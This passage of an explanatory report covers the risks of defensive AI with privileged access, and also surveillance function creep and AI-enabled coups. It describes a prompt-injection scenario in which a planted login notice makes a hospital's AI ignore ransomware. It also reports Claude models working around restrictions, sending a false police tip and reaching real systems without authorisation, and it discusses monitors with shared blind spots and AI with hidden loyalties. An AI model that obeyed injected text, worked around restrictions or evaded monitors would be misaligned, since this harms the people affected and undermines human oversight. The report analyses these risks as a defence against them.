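|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Vendor's build system | Signed updates to network-management software | Fewer than 18,000 customers installed the back door; about 109 organisations exploited | About nine months |
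| Kaseya, 2021 | Flaws in service providers' servers | Providers' control over customers' machines | Fewer than 60 direct customers and 1,500 businesses below them | Hours |
| eScan, January 2026 | Regional update server | Antivirus updates | No count given | Same day at Darktrace's customers |
| Stryker, March 2026 | Administrator's account | Control of the company's laptops and phones | Nearly 80,000 devices reported; 40,000 laptops confirmed | Same day for the wipe; unknown for the break-in |
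| N-able, August 2026 | Login flaw in management servers | Remote control of customers' machines | Nine organisations, one machine each, in one investigated case; total undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The detection times reflect the attackers' aims more than the defenders' skill. Ransomware and mass wiping are hard to miss, so Kaseya and Stryker found out quickly, but only once the damage had begun. The SolarWinds hackers wanted to read other people's files for as long as possible, so they took care to leave everything working. For a destructive attack, the more useful measure is how long defenders have between the first harmful order and the last. At Stryker that was about three hours, when most of its American staff were asleep.

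### Why organisations keep the console

Despite these risks, large organisations need central management to install security fixes quickly. If a company with 40,000 computers installed every fix by hand, at ten minutes a machine, one round would take about 6,700 hours, or a month's work for 40 technicians. Microsoft releases a new set of fixes every month, so the technicians would never finish, and the last machines in each round would stay open to known attacks for weeks.

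The WannaCry attack of May 2017 gives an idea of the harm that can follow when organisations manage their computers separately. WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. It disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England, the bodies that run its hospitals and other services. Britain's National Audit Office found that all the infected health service organisations had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Each organisation looked after its own computers, and central warnings had not been enough to get them all to install the fix.

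Central management also helps after a break-in. Defenders have to search every machine for the back doors that the N-central attackers left behind, and searching by hand would give the attackers weeks to use them. Without a service provider's console, a small firm with no technical staff would often have nobody looking after its computers.

Defenders would do better to limit which orders one console can give and how fast it can give them. A company of Stryker's size may need to erase a few dozen lost or stolen devices on a bad day. If its console had been limited to wiping 100 devices an hour, the three-hour attack would have wiped about 300 instead of nearly 80,000. The limit would have to be one that a Global Administrator could not change, since the intruders had created their own Global Administrator account. It would also slow the company down if it ever needed to erase many devices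 quickly, for example after thieves emptied a warehouse of laptops.

Patching is harder to restrict in this way, because anyone who can install software on a machine can do almost anything to it. A console that accepts only updates signed by the vendor would block a thief with an administrator's password, but it would have accepted the tainted version of Orion. Limiting how fast updates spread would help against both, since most routine updates can go out in stages. Emergency fixes need a faster route, which would be the weak point because an attacker will try to use it first.

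## What changes when the privileged defender is an AI model?

An AI model with administrator rights has all the dangers of older security software, and some new ones. Falcon's sensors ran fixed code, and Stryker's console carried out direct orders. A language model, the kind of AI behind most of today's agents, decides what to do based on the text it receives, and attackers can write some of that text. It also chooses its own steps and takes them faster than people can review them. Because models are easy to copy, defenders may run thousands of copies with the same weaknesses.

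### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. If an operator asks it to summarise an email, a sentence in the email that looks like an instruction may change what the model does. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an attacker plants such text on purpose.

A defensive AI cannot easily avoid hostile text, because its job is to read what attackers send. Suppose the hospital's AI monitors login records, which store whatever anyone on the internet types as a username, even when the login fails. An attacker could type a notice that the radiology server is undergoing approved tests and that its alerts need no response. If the AI acts on the notice, it ignores the ransomware on that server. A different notice might lead it to disconnect a healthy server. The attacker would have partly captured the system without a password, so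 stronger login checks would not have helped.

Developers train models to disregard instructions in untrusted text, and filters can remove the obvious ones. Both reduce the risk, but neither reliably separates instructions from data. It is safer to assume that some injected instructions will succeed and to limit what they can do. The hospital could restrict the AI that reads login records to two answers, "suspicious" and "harmless". An attacker might still trick it into giving the wrong answer, but could not make it wipe a laptop.

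Splitting the work among several AI agents does not create such a limit by itself. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. In one kind of attack it describes, hostile text passes through uncompromised agents until it reaches one with a privileged tool. At the hospital, one agent might summarize the records for another that controls the network. The network agent would then receive the false notice as another agent's summary, with no sign that an outsider wrote it. Injected text can also stay in a shared memory and influence later work. *SoK* suggests that later checks may need to trace a message's origin, and the authority behind it, along the whole chain. The same arrangement of agents can raise or lower the risk depending on the models and their roles, so the paper does not conclude that several agents are always less secure than one.

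### The hijacked tool at Binance

The hackers who stole about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 used one of the company's internal AI tools, though published accounts do not describe the tool as defensive. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the North Korean hackers began the operation in June. They got into two engineers' computers with a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement, and later drained the money through a third engineer's computer. On 20 October they used the AI tool to help them reach two more engineers' computers.

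Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that this was the only new thing about the attack. The other steps included a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, put more weight on the attackers' use of AI. He said AI makes hacking much easier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). If Segal's list is right, this theft is weak evidence for Zhao's view, although hackers may well use AI for steps that don't require it.

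Segal did not explain how the hackers controlled the tool, so the theft is not evidence about prompt injection either. They may have used it from an engineer's account, in which case the remedy is least privilege for both the tool and the engineer. Binance said after the theft that it would invest more in AI-enabled detection, according to an earlier report in The Jerusalem Post. A better detector might catch the next intruder sooner, but if it can also act on engineers' computers, the intruder could hijack it too.

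### Agents that exceed their instructions

An AI agent can also do harm without an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by the company's model, Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

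In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the police while carrying out example tasks that Anthropic had set it to invent on randomly selected webpages. On the night of 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

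The police site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached a detective. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Hospital staff would probably notice much sooner if a defensive AI disconnected a drug pump, but an AI that wrongly dismissed genuine alerts could go unnoticed for as long as the tip did.

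Anthropic classifies most of the behaviours in its October report as "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. Persistence would be especially dangerous in a defender. Suppose the hospital's AI tries to isolate an infected server, but the network blocks the command because a surgeon is using the server's images. A persistent agent might look for a stored administrator password and try again.

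The more serious cases came from tests of Claude's ability to attack computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

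None of these agents was defending anything, so the cases show only how agents exceed their instructions. The rate of 9 in 43 is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the testers had asked for an attack and turned off the safeguards that ship with public models. In the four earlier incidents, Anthropic found that Claude kept to the exercise it was given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what it had done. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack. That is less reassuring for defenders, who often ask an AI to attack their own systems to find weak points. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

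### Reviewing work at machine speed

Even rare misbehaviour adds up when an agent works quickly. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety tests of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01% of its responses. At a rate just below that, a defensive AI that gave 100,000 responses a day could do this nearly ten times a day. The figure excludes any cases the monitoring missed. Anthropic urged organisations in Project Glasswing, which use its models to find software flaws, not to run Mythos Preview unmonitored.

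People cannot do all that monitoring themselves. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models had read, written and done. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. One person spending five minutes on each would need about 400 working years. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026) links to a report that OpenAI had also alerted more than 100 groups to rogue activity by its agents and was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data to learn how far it went.

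AI reviewers miss things too. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts relied on an AI agent and overlooked a set in which Claude had reached the internet, so the company did not find a January incident until August. In the larger search, Claude reviewed the work of Claude models and found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is good evidence about misbehaviour that Claude can recognise, but much weaker evidence about any blind spot that the reviewer and the agents share. Anthropic was also assembling transcripts for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. An outside review may help more with shared blind spots than another pass by Claude.

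Reviewing an action afterward cannot stop it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that detects, in real time, when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier then blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This can prevent harm, but only if somebody has specified the behavior to detect. The classifier might not have caught the police tip, because that agent was supposed to be using websites.

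### Ten monitors with one blind spot

Adding more monitors helps less when they tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of attacks. If ten monitors make mistakes independently, the chance that all of them miss a given attack is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. But if the ten are identical copies that read the same data, they may all miss the same attacks, which would leave the chance at one in ten.

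Most groups of monitors fall between these extremes. The table adds a case in which 1% of attacks exploit a blind spot that all the monitors share. The monitors miss other attacks independently, and each still misses 10% of all attacks.

| Number of monitors | Attacks missed by all: independent errors | 1% shared blind spot | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
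| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% | 10% |

With the small shared blind spot, three monitors do nearly as well as ten. Even that result overstates the protection if attackers can learn, because an attacker who discovers the blind spot will use it every time, and all ten monitors will miss every attack.

Copies of a language model don't always give the same answer, because their output is partly random and operators can give them different instructions and data. But products with different brand names may run on the same model, and customers may not be able to see this software monoculture. Yang and colleagues warn that when agents share a model or sources, their agreement can make the evidence seem stronger than it is.

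Independent monitors also raise more false alarms than identical copies. Suppose each of ten monitors wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, and any one of them can disconnect a machine. Independent monitors would disconnect a machine in nearly 10% of harmless events, while identical copies would do so in 1% because they all flag the same events. A hospital can therefore tolerate more variety among monitors that alert a technician than among monitors that disconnect machines without approval.

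### A model from bank supervision

Bank supervisors have long studied how separate firms can fail together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies the supervisors' methods to AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve system, but the views are their own and the paper is preliminary.

Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the money lost and the amount owed. The formula can be adapted to an AI agent by multiplying the chance of a harmful action, its severity and its blast radius. If an agent wrongly shuts down all 2,000 machines it can reach in one task out of 10,000, and each shutdown costs $500, the expected harm is $100 per task.

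Expected harm does not capture the main danger of a shared model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each face a 1% chance a year that their defensive AI fails badly. On average ten fail each year, whether or not they share a model. In the worst 1% of years, an average of about 19 hospitals fail if the failures are independent, but all 1,000 fail if they share a model that fails everywhere at once. Adding more hospitals lowers the proportion that fail in those years only if the failures are independent.

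A deliberate attacker makes matters worse. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a widely shared model attracts attacks when the attacker's gain grows with the number of users but the cost of the attack does not. Better detection may then push the attacker towards irreversible harm. Each firm also spends too little on prevention, because part of the benefit goes to other firms.

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, prevention means taking a dangerous capability out of an agent's reach, or cutting the dependence that lets one fault affect everyone. Once an agent can no longer erase every laptop, even a cleverer attacker cannot regain that ability through it. Detection, by contrast, has to improve every time attackers do. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk and that the remedy is to limit dependence on any single model in advance. They extend the analysis to what they call the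 "defensive monoculture". Their analysis is a reason to use a defensive AI mainly for prevention and to build its monitors on different models.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The result on irreversible harm depends on assuming that review cannot intercept the harmful action, which makes detection fail almost by definition. But designers can often choose whether an action can be intercepted. Anthropic's classifier blocks some actions before they run, and a second approver at Stryker could have refused the wipe. The assumption fits a leak of medical records better, since a leak may be complete before anyone sees it.

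Much of the damage in the earlier cases was also partly reversible. Technicians repaired the machines that CrowdStrike's update crashed, and the company limited the harm by quickly withdrawing the file. Nagaraj and Lee accept that detection and limits on how far damage can spread work well for reversible harm confined to one firm.

The claim that an attack takes no more effort when there are more users is only partly true of SolarWinds, because the hackers had to work on each customer separately. The claim would be closer to true if AI agents did that work.

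Using different models may also reduce risk less than simple arithmetic suggests. Nagaraj and Lee warn that agents that defer to each other more under stress can fail together even if they run on different models. A compromised agent can mislead the others in ordinary language, and models from different companies may share blind spots if they learned from much the same text.

The alternatives may also be weaker, particularly when governments or developers restrict access to the best models. A single monitor that misses 2% of attacks does better than three independent monitors that each miss 30%, because the three together still miss 2.7%. Keeping the strong monitor and adding one of the weak ones is better than either option, since it cuts misses to 0.6% if their errors are independent.

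Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers in their paper and call calibration to real data the central open problem. Their model gives good reasons to fear a shared failure, but a hospital cannot use it to estimate how likely one is or to decide how to split a budget between prevention and detection.

### What AI defenders do better than people

These dangers have to be weighed against the amount of defensive work that AI can do. The decades-old PHP flaws are one example, and Clayton's account of the bank and airline outages implies that AI scanners were finding flaws faster than institutions could safely repair them. Anthropic's review of 9.2 million transcripts would have been impractical with human readers. A small hospital with no security staff may realistically have to choose between an imperfect AI monitor and no monitor at all.

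The models are also becoming less reckless, at least in tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18–25% of one set of coding tests, compared with 40–48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The improvement is large, but these were artificial tests in which evaluators supplied the beginning of the model's response, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in normal work.

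Finding flaws is also the kind of prevention that Nagaraj and Lee's argument favours. Once developers repair a flaw and customers install the repair, attackers can no longer use it, however capable their AI is. The work needs little authority, because an AI can study a copy of the pharmacy software on an isolated computer, and propose and test a repair there, without permission to access a working machine or read a patient's record. If it misses a flaw, another company's AI can examine the same code.

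Defenders may be tempted to give an AI broad authority when repairs need installing. Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws in a hospital's software and its technicians can check 50 repairs a week. The last repair waits 20 weeks, and attackers with similar AI may find the same flaw in the meantime. The hospital could let the AI install everything at once, but one bad repair might stop work in every ward. It could instead let the AI install repairs in stages, with a separate program that can halt the rollout. This would still be much faster than waiting for the technicians, and the AI would never need control of the whole hospital at once.

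## Did surveillance built against terrorism stay within that purpose?

An AI that looks for people planning an attack needs records about people, unlike one that repairs software, and whoever holds those records can search them for other reasons. Using a power or database beyond the purpose that justified it is called function creep. It can happen without anyone breaking the law, because legislators and judges may widen the rules.

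Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which gave American police and intelligence agencies new powers to collect records and carry out searches. Later laws and programmes added more. Agencies kept some of these powers largely to terrorism and espionage investigations, but used them on far more people than the public knew. They came to use another mainly for drug investigations.

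### Phone records and the word "relevant"

Section 215 of the Act let the FBI obtain "any tangible things", such as business records, for investigations of terrorism or espionage. The FBI needed an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. After Congress amended the law in 2006, the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to an authorised investigation.

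A car-hire company's file on a suspect would clearly be relevant to an investigation. In May 2006 the government persuaded the court that the phone records of millions of people who were not suspected of anything were relevant too. It argued that calls made by terrorists under investigation appeared somewhere in the records, and that analysts could trace those calls only if they had all the records in one place. This, it said, made the whole collection relevant, even though almost every call in it was innocent. By that reasoning, almost any large database is relevant to almost any investigation.

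The National Security Agency (NSA) collected the phone numbers, times and lengths of calls every day, but not what people said. An analyst with reasonable suspicion about one number could look up every number in contact with it, then those numbers' contacts, and then theirs. If each number had 100 contacts, three steps would reach about a million numbers. Officials said the NSA started these searches from fewer than 300 numbers in 2012.

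The court allowed searches only for counterterrorism, and the NSA largely kept to that limit, but it broke the court's rule about suspicion. In January 2009 an automated alert system was checking each day's new records against 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the required standard of suspicion. The NSA had told the court otherwise, and later explained that no single person there had fully understood how the system worked.

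Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the programme in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, then examined a dozen cases that officials had offered as successes. In January 2014 it reported that it had found none in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In one case, the programme had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, but the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. He had sent money to a Somali militant group and was not planning an attack.

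Officials also valued the programme because it let analysts quickly check, after an attack, whether the attackers had contacts in the United States. If they found none, investigators could look elsewhere. Three of the board's five members thought this benefit too small to justify the collection, while two opposed ending it.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection, and in June Congress prohibited it. Phone companies then kept the records, and the NSA had to ask for those linked to a specific target. This was a real reform, but the narrower system still gathered 434 million call records in 2018 under orders against 11 targets. The NSA suspended the system in 2019 and deleted the data, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies. PCLOB found that the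 system had cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation.

### Letters without a judge

A national security letter is an FBI demand for phone, financial or credit records. No judge approves it, and it usually forbids the recipient to tell anyone. Before 2001 the FBI needed specific facts suggesting that the records concerned a foreign power or its agent. To speed up terrorism investigations, the PATRIOT Act required only that the records be relevant to a national security investigation and let the heads of local FBI offices sign the letters.

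The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2007 that the FBI's requests for records through national security letters had risen from about 8,500 in 2000 to 56,507 in 2004. Between 2003 and 2005, the share concerning US persons, mainly citizens and permanent residents, grew from 39% to 53%. In a sample of 77 investigation files, 17 contained possible violations that the FBI had not reported. FBI staff had also sent phone companies more than 700 "exigent letters", in which they claimed an emergency and often promised a subpoena that nobody had requested.

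The inspector general found no criminal misconduct, and agents called the letters indispensable. Most requests concerned terrorism, and most of the rest concerned espionage, so the purpose changed much less than the number of people affected. ODNI reports that the FBI still makes between 29,000 and 38,000 requests a year.

### Secret searches in drug cases

Police with a search warrant normally have to tell the owner about the search. A delayed-notice warrant lets them do so later, usually within 30 days. Section 213 of the PATRIOT Act added this power to federal law. Its supporters argued that immediate notice could tip off a terrorist cell.

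In the year to September 2013, the federal courts' administrative office counted 11,129 requests for these warrants and extensions. Only 51 (0.5%) concerned terrorism, while 9,401 (84%) concerned drugs. Three years earlier, 37 of 3,970 requests concerned terrorism.

This is the clearest gap between the law's justification and its use, but the law allowed that use from the start. Section 213 covered every federal crime, and some courts had allowed delayed notice in drug cases before 2001. Legislators approved a general police power during an emergency, largely because it could be used against terrorism, which has been its rarest use.

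### Fusion centres

Fusion centres are offices where local, state and federal officials pool information about threats. The federal government began funding them after 2001 so that local police could pass on signs of terrorism. Many soon expanded their work to cover "all crimes" or "all hazards", because burglary and flooding are far more common than terrorism in most states.

In October 2012 a Senate subcommittee published an inquiry into 610 draft reports that fusion centres had sent to the Department of Homeland Security over 13 months. The department's reviewers had cancelled 188 of them because they contained nothing useful or might violate privacy rules. One was about a leaflet in which a motorcycle club advised its members to be polite when police stopped them. Of the 386 unclassified reports that the department published, only 94 had any connection to terrorism. The subcommittee found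 none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to stop an active plot. The department could not say how much it had spent on the centres, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

The department called the inquiry out of date and misleading. It fairly objected that the subcommittee counted reports sent to Washington and gave little weight to the help that centres gave local police. The cancelled drafts also show that reviewers caught some bad reports. But three-quarters of the published reports had nothing to do with terrorism, so the counterterrorism network was plainly being used for other purposes.

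### Section 702 and searches for Americans

Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008. The section lets the government make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The surveillance court approves the rules each year but doesn't approve individual targets, who numbered about 350,000 in 2025.

The statute allows targeting "to acquire foreign intelligence information", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026). That phrase covers much more than terrorism, so the law always allowed reading a foreign government's messages. But intelligence officials promoted the programme as a tool against terrorism when Congress debated renewing it, according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025).

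Congress added drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence in April 2024. The court rejected the government's first application to use the new power because the procedures did not explicitly include a stricter test for information about Americans. It approved a corrected application in April 2025. This was function creep too, but legislators voted for it openly and a judge made the government change its procedures. The NSA and CIA can generally search the raw messages collected for this purpose, but the FBI cannot.

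The FBI's searches for Americans have been disputed for much longer. When a foreign target emails somebody in Chicago, the government receives both sides of the conversation. The FBI gets the data from the roughly 3% of targets who are relevant to its own national security investigations, and it can search that data for an American's name without a warrant. In December 2024 a federal trial judge in New York ruled that the Constitution generally requires a warrant for such searches. Three appeals courts have upheld the collection itself.

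The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that improper searches rose sharply from about 2016. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's practices violated the statute and the Constitution. A court opinion from April 2022 describes later searches for 133 people arrested around the time of the protests over George Floyd's murder, and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the donors' search terms were connected closely enough to foreign influence to justify a search.

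Searches then fell steeply. ODNI's annual reports count the different search terms that the FBI used for Americans, in years that run from December to November:

| Year | FBI search terms for US persons |
|---|---|
| 2021 | About 2.96 million |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

These numbers count search terms, not suspects. One person may account for ten terms, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses. If the FBI runs 50 terms as a batch and one concerns an American, its systems count all 50. About 1.9 million of the 2021 terms related to possible victims of foreign hackers attacking critical infrastructure, so much of the peak was defensive work.

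Even so, the reforms changed how the FBI behaves. Agents must now write down their reasons for searching the data for an American and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department audits every recorded search of this kind. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official fact sheet, puts compliance at 98.9%, which would mean about 80 improper searches a year at the 2025 search volume. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that most of the recent violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. From 2023 through 2025, the FBI opened no ordinary criminal investigation of an American based on Section 702 data.

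The compliance rate covers only searches that the FBI recorded as searches. In August 2024 Justice Department lawyers learned that agents were using an "advanced filter function" to find the messages of people in contact with a foreign target. Agents chose a case or an account from a drop-down menu, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), and the department concluded that this was a search. The FBI later switched the tool off, but it had neither tracked nor audited these searches. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that as a result nobody knows the true totals or compliance rates for 2024 and 2025. The fall from millions is too large for the unrecorded searches to explain, but the search counts for those two years are minimums.

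### What the agencies gain

The case for Section 702 is much stronger than the case for collecting phone records in bulk. PCLOB reported in July 2014 that the programme had been the first to reveal unknown terrorists or plots in about 30 cases. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) credits it with helping to capture terrorists, defend infrastructure from cyberattacks and intercept drugs. In 2025, 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the president's intelligence summary, contained NSA information from the programme. That percentage measures how widely agencies use the data, but not how often they need it, because other sources might have been enough for some articles. Most of the details that could show whether the data was needed are classified.

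PCLOB's staff also argue that searching for Americans has helped avert threats to life and infrastructure. They worry that agents now search too little because of the paperwork, repeated audits and fear for their careers. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general the same. If they are right, the reforms have reduced security in a way that the falling number of searches doesn't measure. Not all of the remaining searches are routine. Searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and similar subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.

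The programme that began with a specific foreign target produced far more than the one that collected everybody's records in advance, and this difference matters for the design of a defensive AI.

### Four ways a limit gives way

Loose legal terms let an agency expand a power without asking for a new one, as "relevant" did for phone records. The rule for Section 702 searches was also so unclear that FBI and Justice Department lawyers disagreed about it, according to a summary of an inspector general's report by the privacy group EPIC (2022). In 2024 Congress extended the duty to assist with Section 702 to almost any service provider with access to communications equipment, with exceptions such as homes, hotels and restaurants. The government promised to use this extension narrowly and told PCLOB that it has. A later government could read the law more broadly, so narrower wording would be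 safer than a promise.

Surveillance can spread beyond its original purpose even when the wording is clear, because stored data is easy to reuse. Once an agency holds a database, another search takes almost no effort, while collecting the same information again would take time and perhaps a warrant. FBI systems used to include Section 702 data in searches by default. Agents now have to opt in, a small change that the inspector general considered effective. Agencies can also buy personal information from commercial data brokers. More than 25 civil society groups asked Congress in November 2026 to stop these purchases, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

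Secrecy delays correction. The public could not challenge the 2006 reading of "relevant" for seven years because it did not know the reading existed. Agencies have a good reason to hide their methods from their targets, but they have also withheld legal rulings that legislators needed. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court approved Section 702 collection for another year but objected to the filtering tools agencies were using. The public learned of this only through a newspaper, on 9 April (The American Prospect, 2026), and the ruling was still unpublished in early December. In June, days before a deadline for renewing the law, the Cato Institute (2026) complained that the FBI did not plan to start releasing records of its violations until August, beginning with just 128 pages.

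Internal watchdogs can make up for some of this secrecy, but they have become weaker. PCLOB's 2026 report is a staff report because the board has too few members to vote. In 2025 the FBI told its understaffed internal audit office that it would lose its separate status.

Weak expiry dates are the remaining mechanism. Congress gave Section 702 an end date so that it would have to reconsider the programme, and in 2024 it set that date for April 2026. In April it passed two short extensions, the second of which cleared the House by 261 votes to 111 and moved the deadline to 12 June (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). The law then lapsed, but collection continued. The court's approval in March lasts a year whatever happens to the law, and companies still have to hand over data (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*,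 2026). The agencies can therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law expired.

In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would endanger lives. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress takes office, while Senator Ron Wyden and others opposed renewal without major reforms. These opponents have long demanded that searches about Americans require a warrant. One proposal would attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, leaving less room for a separate debate.

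Section 215 has stayed in use even longer after its expiry in March 2020. The old version still applies to investigations that began before then and to offences that began or occurred before then. All 17 orders for business records that ODNI counted from 2023 to 2025 relied on this exception. Section 213, on secret searches, never had an expiry date. An end date would be a stronger check if it also ended collection under existing approvals and required agencies to delete data they no longer had authority to gather.

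### AI and merged government records

Governments can also build a surveillance database from records that people supplied for other reasons. In March 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data, to reduce waste and fraud. The next month, the tax authority agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE requested addresses for roughly 1.28 million people and received about 47,000 before a federal judge halted the arrangement in November.

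The news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 that ICE was using ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir, to map possible deportation targets. The tool scored how likely each address was to be correct, and some addresses came from the federal health department. The Department of Homeland Security's published list of AI uses includes a Palantir system that uses language models to summarise tips from the public for ICE. None of these records came from counterterrorism programmes, so they show how easily data can be reused more than how anti-terrorism powers spread to other purposes.

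Reuse of this kind also happens outside the United States. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems for surveillance and policing, including American number-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and a Chinese policing platform. It found that authorities used administrative data for law enforcement, and that users neglected the human checks meant to restrain the systems. Because it covers well-documented and controversial systems, it can't show how often ordinary ones go wrong.

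They found that centralised systems under security agencies often escaped formal oversight, but fragmented ones spread responsibility so widely that it was hard to hold anyone to account. Dividing control could therefore weaken accountability, so separate services would need a named controller for each database and a record of who requested each search.

AI could also weaken the reforms that worked at the FBI, because they worked partly by making searches take more effort. Spending five minutes justifying each of the 2.96 million search terms used in 2021 would have taken agents more than 100 working years. A language model could quickly write that many plausible justifications, and another could approve them. A defensive AI with access to personal records would need a limit on the number of searches, controlled by someone who cannot run them.

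## Could control of a defensive AI help a small group take power?

The agencies that stretched their surveillance powers after 2001 still had to answer to courts and legislators, however slowly. A more extreme misuse of a defensive AI would be to remove those checks. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy.

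### Why coups need accomplices

Anyone who wants to take over a country needs soldiers to surround the parliament, engineers to cut off the broadcasters, and officials to keep paying salaries afterwards. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly or warn somebody. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* credits them with probably preventing something much worse.

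Some coups have needed only a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out of the way. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies. Forethought attributes this to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers are loyal too. The expectation matters because few people will join a plot they think will fail.

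If AI systems did the work of soldiers, engineers and officials, someone trying to seize power would no longer have to persuade those people to help. Forethought describes three routes to power that this would open.

AI systems could end up openly loyal to one leader even if nobody set out to seize power. A head of state who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to want military AI to follow orders, and developers in a hurry may never decide what it should do when an order breaks the law.

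AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, passing every test while serving someone else. Forethought thinks the person most likely to plant such a loyalty is an executive at an AI company whose own AI systems do most of the research. The executive could order each generation of AI to build the same loyalty into the next, until a loyal version reached the army. The closest case so far is the SolarWinds software update, which carried malicious code despite having the company's valid signature. In 2025 Forethought judged that people could train an AI to deceive, but only crudely, and that it would be hard to do this to a prominent model without colleagues noticing.

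The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few people have much better AI than everyone else for hacking, designing weapons or planning. They could break into the army's systems even if the government had never bought AI from them. Exclusive access also makes hidden loyalties harder to find, because outside auditors would have weaker tools than the company they were checking.

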